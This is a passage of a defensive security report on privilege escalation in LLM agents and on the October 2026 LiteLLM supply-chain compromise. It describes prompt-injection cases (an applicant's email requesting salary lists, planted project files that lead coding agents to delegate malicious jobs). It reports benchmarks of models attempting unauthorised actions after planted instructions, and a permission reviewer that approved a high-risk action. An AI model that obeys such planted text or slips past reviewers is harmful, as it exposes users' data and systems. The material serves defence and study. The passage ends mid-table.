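Checking the employee's permissions as well as the agent's would stop this attack, but not every attack on the same database. Suppose the HR director, who may read salaries, asks the agent to summarise a job applicant's email, and the email contains an instruction to send the applicant the salary list. The director and the agent both have permission, so only the task rules out the query. The agent should therefore act only where the user, the agent and the task all permit it:

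allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ actions the task needs

The symbol ∩ keeps only what appears in every set.

| Request | User may read salaries | Agent may read salaries | Task needs salaries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee asks for all salaries | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| HR director asks for all salaries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| HR director asks for an email summary, and the email asks for salaries | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
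| HR director asks an agent that has no access to the HR database | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |

This rule would block some useful work if applied strictly. An employee might ask for the company's average salary, which an agent can't calculate without reading records the employee isn't allowed to see. Hardy's compiler similarly had to write statistics to a file that users couldn't change. A solution is a separate tool that returns only the average and rejects groups small enough to reveal one person's pay. Employees get permission to use the tool, which alone has permission to read the records.

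Software can look up what the user and the agent are allowed to do, but determining what the task needs requires judgment. Siu and colleagues describe ideal functions that would identify which text caused an action, where the text came from and whether the action served the user's goal, but real systems can only approximate them.

Even the task condition is difficult to define. In another of the paper's examples, a recipe website tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment cards to charge. Siu and colleagues call this a violation, although buying the ingredients serves the task. Yet the source-authorisation clause in their combined formula would allow the purchase, because it permits outside instructions when the resulting action serves the task. A check therefore has to cover the particular card, account or recipient as well as the type of action.

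### Three failures that need different checks

| Failure | Example | Check that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A user borrows the agent's permissions | An employee asks for everyone's salaries | Compare the action with the user's permissions |
| Outside content steers the agent | An applicant's email asks for the salary list | Compare the action and its details with the task |
| Low-trust text becomes a higher-ranking instruction | An agent passes text from a file to a second agent, which receives it as the user's request | Keep a record of where the text came from |

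MITRE's entry for agent tool invocation doesn't separate these failures, but it warns that an agent may open other applications indirectly, for instance through a link that launches an app and performs an action in it. Such an action can bypass the usual confirmation, and a defender who reviews only the agent's listed tools could miss it.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* defines privilege escalation more broadly, as any action outside the smallest set needed to do what the user asked. This definition covers all three failures. It counts an unnecessary web search prompted by an attacker as escalation even if the search gives the attacker no new access. The definition is useful for designing defences, but software can rarely determine in advance which actions a request needs.

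### Permission to use a tool is not permission for every call

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic looked for code that checks the specific values in a model's request, such as the amount and recipient of a payment, before the action takes place.

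All three toolkits limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values the agent passes to those tools against a policy. For example, a refund tool may require the destination to be a valid account, but an attacker's account would meet that requirement. Developers can add their own checks, and Stripe's restricted keys limit what an agent can do overall. The audit didn't cover software that runs on Stripe's own servers.

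To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain carried it out in a mock payment system. A control called ScopeGate refused the identical request. ScopeGate sits between the model and the tools and applies these rules:

1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Restricted values, such as account numbers, must be on an approved list.
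3. A payment must be a real number between zero and a set ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, an action must come with a key from trusted software that prevents repeats.
5. ScopeGate refuses anything that fails a check or causes an error.

| Test of ScopeGate | Requests | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared attempts to get past the checks | 48 unauthorised | 0 |
| A model that revised its attempts after each refusal | 29 unauthorised | 0 |
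| A payment agent running on the model Latam-GPT | 10 unauthorised | 0 |
| Legitimate requests from two other models | 10 authorised | 0 |

The prepared attempts exposed a bug in an earlier version of ScopeGate, which accepted a special value meaning "not a number" as a payment amount, so fixed rules can still contain ordinary programming errors. Ten legitimate requests are also too few to show that ScopeGate rarely blocks real work. If it wrongly refused a quarter of such requests, it would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

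ScopeGate can stop an email from redirecting a payment, but none of its published steps compares a request with the permissions of the user who made it. An operator would need separate policies for different users to stop an employee from using the agent to exceed their own permissions.

A related benchmark measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised action after reading planted instructions. The average rate was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models suited to high-volume work and 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Results varied widely within each group, and the flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted one.

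Rewording the planted text to present the action as a necessary part of the user's task raised GLM-4.7's rate from 28.3% to 100%. Mellafe Zuvic wrote all the cases behind that comparison, and each involved a single exchange, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. They still show that switching an agent to a cheaper model can make it much easier to steer, so the team should test the agent again after a switch.

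### When text gains rank

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. The operator's standing instructions (system instructions) rank highest, followed by the user's requests. Text that arrives through tools, such as files and web pages, ranks lowest and shouldn't direct the model at all. To identify each source, the model relies on labels from the harness, the software that assembles its input and runs its tools.

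*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the harness escalates text by presenting it at a higher rank than it had when it first entered the agent. The ranks, from lowest to highest, are tool, user and system.

In He and colleagues' main attack, a coding agent reads files from a project the attacker controls, and the files lead it to delegate a job to a second agent. The harness delivers the job as a user message, although no user wrote it, and the second agent carries it out. He and colleagues distinguish this from prompt injection because the harness itself changes the message's label, but the attack still begins with an agent acting on planted text.

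The team tested six harnesses on 13 goals, such as stealing a service key, deleting a database and opening remote access. The malicious code was always in plain text, so the models could recognise it. For comparison, the team first tried three existing attack methods that left the text at its original rank, with up to ten attempts in each case.

| Harness and model | Goals reached by the best existing method | Goals reached through delegation | Success per attempt through delegation |
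|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

These figures are for agents that could act without review. Part of the difference may come from the subtler approach the researchers used for Claude Code after finding that it scrutinised direct orders to delegate. A closer comparison suggests that labelling a request as a user message also matters. GPT-5.5 refused to start a server with an obvious backdoor when the request came from a file, but started it when the same request arrived as a user message.

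Three of the harnesses offer automatic permission review, in which a second model judges each action before it runs. The review stopped all the existing attacks, but attacks through delegation still achieved every goal. In one case the reviewer approved an action it had rated high-risk because the record appeared to show that the user had accepted the risk.

Text in a file can also gain a user's authority without delegation, because some harnesses save a goal or scheduled task and later present it as a user message. In tests of four such features across three harnesses, all 13 attack goals succeeded in each. These attacks can be hard to trace because the agent may act long after it read the file.

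An attacker can also give text the highest rank by getting it into a custom agent's settings, which the harness loads as system instructions. When those instructions openly described the malicious behaviour, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of goal and set-up, and Claude Code refused every time. When the instructions only referred to a separate malicious script, the attack succeeded in all 117. Models can therefore resist some high-ranking instructions, but mainly when the harm is visible in the instructions themselves.

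The definition used by He and colleagues suggests fixing this by ensuring that copying text never raises its rank. The text should keep its origin label when an agent delegates, saves or schedules a job, and a reviewer should accept only a person's own messages as consent. But a delegated job often mixes the user's request with details from files. If the harness gave the whole job the lowest rank, the agent receiving it might refuse legitimate work, so the harness should pass on the user's own words separately.

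### Rules that follow data between tools

Mandatory access control enforces central rules that a program can't override. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* applies it to agents in a system called SEAgent. Its creators first tested three earlier defences in a simulated smart home, where a guest tried to get the owner's agent to open the front door or give someone access:

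- SecAlign trains a model to resist injected instructions. It still often failed when the guest's instruction appeared in the same input as the owner's request.
- IsolateGPT keeps tools separate and checks them against a plan. It failed when a poisoned document reached the model that made the plan.
- CaMeL fixes the sequence of actions before reading outside text. The attacker couldn't add an action, but could change the guest's identity number in a message, so the agent gave the wrong person access.

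The paper also describes a confused deputy attack between agents. A search agent from an outside supplier had no access to the door lock, but it asked the agent that controlled the lock to open the door, and the lock agent did. Checking only the lock agent's permissions would have missed the problem.

SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, how sensitive the action is, and whether it reads, writes or executes. Other labels show whether the tool's output is private or comes from an untrusted source. During a task, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and document collections. Before each tool call, it checks the path in this graph against its rules and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. One rule blocks important write actions after an agent has read unfiltered outside content.

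On AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks and attacks, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.8% against IsolateGPT and never against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, another test set, poisoned documents succeeded in 43% to 55% of cases when they reached IsolateGPT's planning model, but never against SEAgent. SEAgent's results depend on correct labels and on rules written for the types of attack tested. The evidence on attacks between agents comes from case studies because no large benchmark existed.

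SEAgent's effect on ordinary work varied. The table shows how often each system chose the correct tools and details in a set of harmless tasks.

| Tools needed for the task | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 54% | 75% |
| Two | 79% | 37% | 71% |
| Three or more | 63% | 37% | 68% |

This test left out the memory component that SEAgent uses in longer conversations. In a separate test with that component, SEAgent averaged 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent. The paper calls the difference modest, but on tasks that needed two tools, the figure fell from 74.4% to 50.0%.

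SEAgent wrongly blocked two harmless tasks in the main test. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. The suggested fix is to label Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so this would again expose the agent to planted text.

The same difficulty arises in the smart-home case, where the owner had asked the agent to find a guest's identity number in a message and give that guest access. A rule blocking every access change based on a message would stop the attack, but would also block the owner's request when the message was genuine. Asking the owner to confirm the number would let the task continue.

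### When a jailbreak counts as escalation

MITRE classifies a jailbreak (AML.T0054) as defense evasion when the attacker wants withheld information or harmful text, and as privilege escalation when the attacker wants the model to use tools or perform actions.

More precisely, a jailbreak is privilege escalation if the model's refusal was enforcing a permission. If one of Tarn's clerks gets the support agent to write an insulting poem, the clerk can't read or change anything new. But suppose the agent's account can open every hotel's record, and only its written instructions restrict clerks to hotels in their own region. A clerk who talks the agent out of that limit gains access to more records, which is escalation. If the database enforced the limit, the same jailbreak would only produce a failed query.

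Siu and colleagues would call the clerk's trick direct prompt injection, because showing a record is an acceptable task that conflicts with the operator's instructions. They use "jailbreak" only for requests that a model should refuse in every context, such as help with making a weapon. A defender can apply the same test whichever term they use.

Google's bug bounty rules make a similar distinction. In 2023, they excluded jailbreaks that produced prohibited content in a user's own session but included prompt injections that victims couldn't see and that changed their accounts. A later programme excluded jailbreaks and prompt injections as content issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. These rules show which reports Google wanted to reward, so they are only limited evidence for how to define escalation.

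In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view, that any jailbreak is privilege escalation. They argue that privilege in a language model means its willingness to use abilities that training or instructions restrict. On this view, a refusal is a boundary, and bypassing it raises the attacker's privileges. In their seven-stage account of attacks, a jailbreak makes later stages possible, such as gaining a lasting foothold or stealing data.

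This classification is a good reason to investigate every jailbreak of an agent that has tools. It is less useful for reviewing access, because it groups a jailbreak that produces an insulting poem with one that lets an attacker steal a customer record. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that an injected instruction may need no jailbreak if the model would normally perform the requested action. A team that looked only for jailbreaks would miss an injected instruction that made an agent forward an ordinary email to the wrong person.

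### What each defence guarantees and costs

| Defence | What it guarantees | Work it can leave undone | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to rank instructions | Nothing firm, though it makes many attacks less likely to succeed | Tasks the model needlessly refuses or questions | New wording and wrong labels |
| Asking the user to approve | A person can stop the action, if software always waits for an answer | Tasks that stall when nobody answers | A careless user, or one who wants forbidden data |
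| Per-user authorisation outside the model | The agent can't exceed the user's permissions | Tasks that need data the user can't see, unless a narrow tool exists | Harmful actions that the user is allowed to take |
| Mandatory access control | Software blocks every path that matches a blocking rule | Honest tasks that match the same rule | Missing rules and wrong labels |
| Tracking where data came from | Untrusted data can't lead to protected actions, if the labels are complete | Tasks that depend on outside information | Origins lost when a model combines or rewrites text |

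Training is useful because it doesn't require anyone to write rules for each task. Five of the six harnesses that He and colleagues tested completely resisted at least two of the three existing attack methods, and Claude Code, Codex and Kimi resisted all three.

Approval requests work best when they describe the action's real effect. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends showing an email's recipients and attachment instead of asking whether to continue. Software outside the model should fill in those details, because a manipulated model could misdescribe the action. User approval doesn't stop an employee who wants to see everyone's salaries, because that employee will agree to the request, so someone with authority over the data has to decide.

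Another defence is to track where data came from. Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, and related it to information-flow integrity, the principle that untrusted input shouldn't influence trusted actions. This principle is hard to apply to language models because one untrusted paragraph may influence everything a model writes afterwards. A cautious system has to treat all of that output as untrusted, which blocks more legitimate work.

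### Why checks outside the model are firmer, and where they fail

An attacker can keep rewording a message until a model follows it. A check outside the model compares the requested action with a stored policy that the message can't change. It works whether the request came from planted text, a jailbreak or a model poisoned before the company downloaded it.

This protection works only if every action passes through the check and the model's output cannot influence the policy. If the model can add accounts to the approved list, an attacker can steer it into adding the attacker's account.

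The check must also identify the user behind a request, even after several agents have handled it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) aims for a system in which each transfer between agents can only narrow permissions and every privileged action can be traced to a chain of delegation. For example, if a user can read and change a record but asks only for a summary, a second agent given the task should receive a credential that permits only reading. The paper assumes that attackers may control any model's output but not the software that issues and checks credentials.

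Even a correct check can permit a harmful action. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. For example, Tarn's support agent has to send replies to customers, and a check that examines only the recipient can't distinguish a booking confirmation from another hotel's records. Tarn can inspect the content of replies, but limiting what the agent can read is more reliable.

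Tarn could enforce the one-record limit from its access map by having its support software give the agent a temporary reference to the customer's record, similar to one of Hardy's capabilities. The database would reject requests for any other record, and the software would also set the reply address so that the agent could not change it.

A team can test an agent's access controls with a low-permission account and a dummy record that the account is not allowed to see. The team should ask the agent for the record, ask again through a second agent, and then request the record with the same credentials but without the model. The database should deny access every time. If the agent declines but the request without the model succeeds, only the model's refusal is protecting the record.

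## The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026, step by step

In October 2026, an intruder used a leaked key to enter an internal tool that LiteLLM's developers had set up to run agents. The tool held a GitHub token with far more permissions than it needed. The intruder used the token to publish malware through LiteLLM's official release pipeline. The attack combined valid accounts, privilege escalation and supply-chain compromise, and the agent tool's only role was to supply the token.

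LiteLLM published its first report on 21 October, the day of the release, and updated it during the investigation. Two days later, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gave the company's full account. LiteLLM treats this account as definitive because parts of the first report proved inaccurate or incomplete.

The timeline combines their account with The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The last entry comes from the security company Wiz, as reported in Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026).

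| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | A configuration file containing a master key goes into a public repository |
| 10 October | The intruder uses the key and takes a GitHub token |
| 10 October, 22:11 to 22:12 | The intruder runs workflows that copy secrets from the build system |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The intruder overrides protections and changes the release pipeline |
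| 11:39 to 11:40 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes container images |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The intruder deletes records of the release |
| 12:06 | An outside researcher reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | The last malicious container images are gone |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is testing stolen AWS credentials |

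### The key that nobody revoked

The leaked file was in the public repository for lite-harness, a LiteLLM project. The master key gave access to one installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an open-source tool for coordinating agents. LiteLLM's developers quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the commit (the saved change that contained the file) and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

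Overwriting a commit removes it from a project's normal history, but anyone who copied the file still has it. GitHub can also keep showing an overwritten commit to people who know its identifier, and Jensen and Wang's analysis links directly to this one. Removing the file therefore gave little protection, and the key remained valid for 136 days before the intruder used it.

It isn't clear how or when the intruder found the key. They could have copied it before the developers removed the file, or found it in the old commit months later. LiteLLM would have discovered that the supposedly disabled key still worked if it had tried to log in with it once. Aqua had made a similar mistake in March, when it replaced stolen credentials but left at least one old one working.

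### From an agent tool to every repository

The Agent Platform was an experiment in having agents submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, so it needed access to GitHub. Its developers gave it a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, without narrowing the token's scope. They could instead have created a service account that could only propose changes in a few repositories.

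Anyone who controlled the platform could therefore control every repository. Multi-factor login didn't prevent this. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but Jensen and Wang explain that this check doesn't apply to tokens from GitHub's command-line program, which is where this token came from.

The intruder next added code to temporary branches, or working copies, of two internal repositories. When it ran, the code sent the build system's secrets to an address the intruder controlled, including tokens for two engineers with maintainer rights. The intruder deleted the records of both runs within minutes.

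The intruder used other stolen tokens to enter several of LiteLLM's internal systems and searched them mainly for keys to model providers. This suggests that access to models was a motive from the start, although such keys are also easy to sell.

Early reports described the theft differently. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary written before the full account came out, says that LiteLLM thought the token had come from the logs of an internal system exposed to the internet. The company had not yet confirmed how the intruder first got in. A defender who relied on that version might clean up logs but overlook the need to revoke leaked keys.

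### How the official pipeline published malware

LiteLLM builds its releases from a separate repository with strict approval rules. The intruder wanted the pipeline to fetch code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm". They first proposed the change in the ordinary way, using the stolen accounts to make it look legitimate, but couldn't get the required approval. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pushed the change directly.

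Publishing a release also required approval. Normally, an authorised engineer starts a release and a special account approves it, and that account works only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so it could publish fixes more often, allowing one engineer to start a release and any other engineer to approve it. The intruder started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

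The relaxed rule required two accounts, but one person could control both. An intruder who could read every repository might have noticed the change and waited for it, which would explain the eleven days between the theft of the token and the release. The timing could also be a coincidence.

Keeping the office device in use might not have been enough, because, as Jensen and Wang point out, the owner's token could also have removed the requirement to use it. They think the intruder used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs. Their account also weakens the claim in LiteLLM's first report that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls", since controls that one token can switch off are not independent.

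The intruder finished changing the pipeline at least 31 minutes before the malware appeared on PyPI. An alert about the disabled restrictions could have stopped the release if it had reached someone able to act on it. But the changes began at 3:08 a.m. in California, when LiteLLM's staff there were probably asleep. During the clean-up, LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry, so the container images stayed up almost an hour longer than the PyPI package.

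Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, according to The Hacker News, but LiteLLM says it learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00. Both times can be right if the report went to someone else first or sat unread. If people downloaded the malicious release at a steady rate, about half of the downloads came between 12:06 and 13:00.

### What the malware did

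Singh's *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) reports that the release contained a backdoor and a program that stole credentials, both of which ran every time Python started on the machine. The malware could also load further code from a remote server, according to Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026). Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* adds that the malware ran even when the application never loaded LiteLLM, as did the malware in one of the March releases.

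According to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), the malware collected server login keys, cloud credentials, build secrets, tokens for AI development tools and passwords saved in browsers. If the machine ran a LiteLLM gateway, the malware also copied the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. On a cloud machine, it requested the temporary credentials of the machine's role. It then encrypted the collected data and sent it to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's.

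Two groups of users were exposed:

- People who installed LiteLLM from PyPI between 11:39 and 13:23 without pinning an earlier version
- People who ran container images tagged v1.107.0, latest, main-latest or main-stable between 11:46 and 14:20

The attackers could move the main-stable tag, like any other tag, to a malicious image, even though its name suggests a cautious choice. The compromise did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise release.

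According to the Korean summary, users should delete the malicious files before reinstalling a safe version such as 1.106.2. Python's standard installer is a Python program, so starting it first would run the malware again. The machine's owner then has to replace every secret the machine could reach. Rebuilding the machine from a clean image is safer than deleting individual files, because the backdoor may have added others.

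### Why 49,000 downloads are not 49,000 victims

Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to Martin. News reports say that the package was on PyPI for about two hours, which gives roughly 400 downloads a minute. The exact times give a shorter period and a higher rate:

- 49,000 ÷ 120 minutes = about 410 a minute
- 49,000 ÷ 104 minutes = about 470 a minute

Neither rate measures how many organisations lost credentials. Build systems often start with an empty machine and download every package again for each job. If Tarn's pipeline had run 20 times that morning, it would have added 20 downloads to the total but only one victim. Security companies and public mirrors also download new packages automatically, without using them for real work.

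The download count can miss victims too. A company that keeps its own copy of PyPI might download the package once and install it on hundreds of machines. People who fetched a container image may not appear in the count at all.

The attack succeeded only if someone installed the package on a machine that held working credentials and could connect to the attacker's server. Martin writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but the download count doesn't establish that. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, when his article appeared. That is only weak evidence that few were breached, since companies may not know about a theft or may choose not to disclose it.

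The number of downloads was low for LiteLLM. After the March attack, SOCRadar reported 3.4 million downloads a day. At that rate, all versions together would be downloaded about 245,000 times in 104 minutes. The malicious version was downloaded a fifth as many times. Pinned versions and waiting periods may explain part of the difference, though downloads also vary by time of day.

Wiz reported that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was using stolen AWS credentials to check which of Amazon's AI models each account could reach, a pattern it recognised as LLMjacking. PyPI had quarantined the package almost three hours earlier, but a quarantine prevents only new installations. A company that waited until the next working day to replace its keys would have left them usable overnight.

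A one-hour temporary credential would probably have expired before those tests, unless the malware was still running and could fetch a new one.

### The attack in ATT&CK and ATLAS

The intruder gained initial access three times, first to LiteLLM's agent platform, then to users' machines, and then to some users' cloud accounts.

Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* applied one of the tags below, T1546.018, to a similar start-up file in the March malware. The other tags are this report's own, based on comparing the events with the catalogues' definitions. The table lists the two defense evasion steps under the names and numbers ATT&CK used before its April split.

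| Step | Tactic | Best-fitting technique | Another that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the master key in public code | Reconnaissance | Code repositories (T1593.003) | Unsecured credentials (T1552) |
| Enter the agent platform | Initial access | Valid accounts (T1078, AML.T0012) | None |
| Take the owner's GitHub token | Credential access | Credentials from AI agent configuration (AML.T0083) | Steal application access token (T1528) |
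| Use the token to control repositories | Privilege escalation | Cloud accounts (T1078.004) | Application access token (T1550.001), under lateral movement |
| Run workflows that read build secrets | Execution | Poisoned pipeline execution (T1677) | Unsecured credentials (T1552), under credential access |
| Send the secrets out | Exfiltration | Exfiltration over webhook (T1567.004) | None |
| Switch off repository restrictions | Defense evasion | Impair defenses (T1562) | None |
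| Publish the malicious version | Initial access | Compromise software supply chain (T1195.002) | AI software compromise (AML.T0010.001) |
| Delete records of the release | Defense evasion | Indicator removal (T1070) | None |
| Run whenever Python starts | Persistence | Python startup hooks (T1546.018), Snyk's tag | None |
| Copy users' credentials | Credential access | Unsecured credentials (T1552) | Credentials from password stores (T1555), for browser passwords |
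| Test stolen AWS credentials | Initial access | Cloud accounts (T1078.004) | Cloud service discovery (T1526), under discovery |

The first row is based on the assumption that the intruder found the key by searching public code. The last row does not include resource hijacking (T1496), the technique for running up a victim's bill, because Wiz reported only checks on which models were available.

The incident was a supply-chain compromise for LiteLLM's users, but the company itself lost control through a valid key and a token with too many permissions. None of LiteLLM's own suppliers was involved this time.

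### The control that would have broken each step

| Step | Control that would have stopped it | State in October |
|---|---|---|
| The key enters a public repository | Scanning that rejects code containing secrets | Not reported, and any scanner in use missed the key |
| The key keeps working | Revocation, followed by a login attempt with the old key | The process existed and failed |
| An outsider opens the platform | A network limit, or personal logins in place of a shared key | Absent or ineffective |
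| The platform gives up an owner's token | A service account that can only propose changes | Absent |
| Temporary branches can read build secrets | Secrets that only approved branches can read | Absent or ineffective |
| The intruder changes the release source | Approval rules that one token can't switch off | Rules existed and blocked the first attempt, but the owner's token disabled them |
| Two stolen tokens approve the release | Approval from the device in the office | Existed, but LiteLLM had relaxed it that week |
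| Users install the new version | Pinning by hash, or a waiting period of several days | Varied between users |
| The attacker tests stolen credentials | Fast revocation, and roles that can't reach AI models | Varied between users |

Revoking the key in May would have been the easiest fix because the developers already knew it had leaked. Limiting the GitHub token's permissions would have been more dependable, since that would have worked even if nobody had noticed a leak. An intruder with the limited token could still have proposed malicious code, but a maintainer would have had to accept it.

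After March, LiteLLM isolated its build environments and added stricter release checks. The Korean summary also lists trusted publishing on PyPI among the changes. These measures didn't help in October because the intruder changed where the authorised pipeline got its code. The pipeline then published the malware with a valid signature, so the intruder never had to steal a publishing credential.

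Once LiteLLM suspected its GitHub accounts were compromised, it removed every member of its organisation except one trusted account. It locked its public registries and assumed the attacker had copied every credential the company owned. Jensen and Wang write that the company is revoking every token on every internal system and supplier's platform, even where it has no evidence of intrusion. The work is disruptive, but it avoids repeating May's error of leaving one key unrevoked.

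Some of LiteLLM's later changes deal with risks other than the one exploited in October. In November, LiteLLM stopped signing releases with a stored key, so an intruder can no longer steal that key and sign packages elsewhere. The new method would still have signed version 1.107.0, because the official pipeline built it. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed LiteLLM's code for flaws, but the October intruder didn't need a flaw in the code.

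For an organisation with a similar release process, the most direct protection is to keep owners' credentials out of every program, including agent tools. Owners should log in with a hardware key when they need to change a release rule, and any exception that loosens the rules should have an end date. Tarn could check whether its programs hold owners' credentials by listing the GitHub account behind each token available to its agents and build jobs. If the list includes an owner's account, Tarn has the same weakness that LiteLLM had.

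## Detecting misuse, revoking access and testing the defences

Several preventive controls can fail in the same attack, as they did at LiteLLM in October, so defenders also need to notice intruders, cut off their access and practise doing both.

### Records that reveal an intruder

| Record | Techniques it can reveal | Signal | Likely false alarm | What a real credential leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
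| Logins | Phishing, valid accounts | A new device or country, or a new passkey just after a help-desk call | Travel or a replacement phone | A thief with a copied session cookie may never log in |
| Key use by place and model | Valid accounts | A key lists the available models, then runs one it has never used | A developer tries a new model | A thief on the usual machine uses the usual address |
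| Spending | LLMjacking | A sudden rise, or a first charge for an unused service | A busy season or a new feature | Key tests and data theft cost almost nothing |
| Package installs | Supply-chain compromise | A version that isn't in the lock file | An urgent security fix | A malicious release from the official pipeline looks routine |
| Permission changes | Privilege escalation | A new key, a stronger role or a disabled approval rule | Planned maintenance | An intruder with enough permissions changes nothing |
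| Agent tool calls | Agent tool invocation, indirect prompt injection | A call that doesn't fit the user's request | An unusual but genuine request | A harmful call can fit both the task and the user's permissions |

In March, attackers used Aqua's credentials to upload malicious images of the Trivy scanner to Docker Hub, a public container registry. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) describes the uploads as "indistinguishable from normal Aqua Security activity". Aqua, however, could have checked them against the releases it had planned. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), two of the malicious versions had no matching release in Trivy's source repository. A publisher can automatically compare its registry uploads with its source releases and raise an alert for any upload without a match.

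Intruders can also forge the change history that defenders read. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that the attackers copied the author, dates and message of old changes onto their malicious ones. One forged change was dated 2021 but came after a change made in March 2026, which is an impossible order. The forged changes also lacked GitHub's signatures, which the originals had.

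eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* recommends looking for unexpected programs started by AI gateways, abnormal MCP requests and unusual outbound connections. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the security company Darktrace noticed a compromised LiteLLM gateway because it repeatedly contacted cryptocurrency-mining servers. The gateway also had permission to use Amazon's AI models, and an intruder who had only copied its credentials would have produced much less traffic.

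Another useful signal is a script that reads files that store credentials. Security Arsenal publishes a rule for this, covering cloud keys, server login keys and package-publishing tokens. Some legitimate cloud tools are Python programs that read the same files, so the team has to list them as exceptions.

Any one of these signals can produce too many false alarms on its own. Suppose a company has 400 logins a day and 1% look unusual. That gives four alerts a day, or about 1,460 a year, with perhaps one of them a real theft. If the company alerts only when a second, unrelated signal follows, and that signal appears by chance 1% of the time, it gets about 15 false alarms a year.

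In practice, the signals may be related. For example, an engineer on a work trip might log in from abroad and create a key for a demonstration. A thief who triggers only one signal would escape the combined alert, so someone should still review the individual signals each day.

### Connecting agent actions to people

When Tarn's support agent queries the customer database, the database normally records only the agent's service account. To find out who caused the query, Tarn needs to give each incoming email an identifier and attach it to every tool call that follows, including calls by a second agent. If an employee made the request, the record should name that employee.

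The record should also include the tool, the values the agent passed to it, the result and the outside text the agent had read. Tarn could then raise an alert when one email leads the agent to open more than one hotel's record. An honest question from the owner of several hotels might trigger this alert, and an attacker could avoid it by asking for one record at a time in separate emails.

These records may contain private messages and passwords, so few people should be able to read them. They also need protection from deletion, because the October intruder deleted records of LiteLLM's build runs within minutes. Tarn should send its logs straight to a separate account where the administrators of its live systems can't change or delete them.

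### The order of response

1. Preserve the records. Copy the logs and save the disk and memory of each affected machine. One person should do this while others start the next step, because a thief may still be copying data or running up charges.

2. Stop the source of theft. Disconnect infected machines from the network, pause the affected build jobs and agents, and block the malicious package. Docker warns that internal mirrors and caches may keep copies after the public registry has deleted them.

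3. Revoke credentials from the most powerful down. Start with those that can create or read other credentials. Work from a machine that was never exposed, and don't issue replacements yet.

4. End sessions. Log everyone out, cancel refresh tokens and block temporary cloud credentials issued before the clean-up. Remove any keys, accounts, devices and approved apps that the intruder added.

5. Rebuild affected machines from a clean image. Give new credentials only to machines that have been rebuilt or were never exposed.

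6. Check models, agent settings and agent memory for changes. Reconnect each agent only after this check.

At Tarn, step 3 would follow this order:

| Order | Credential | Reason |
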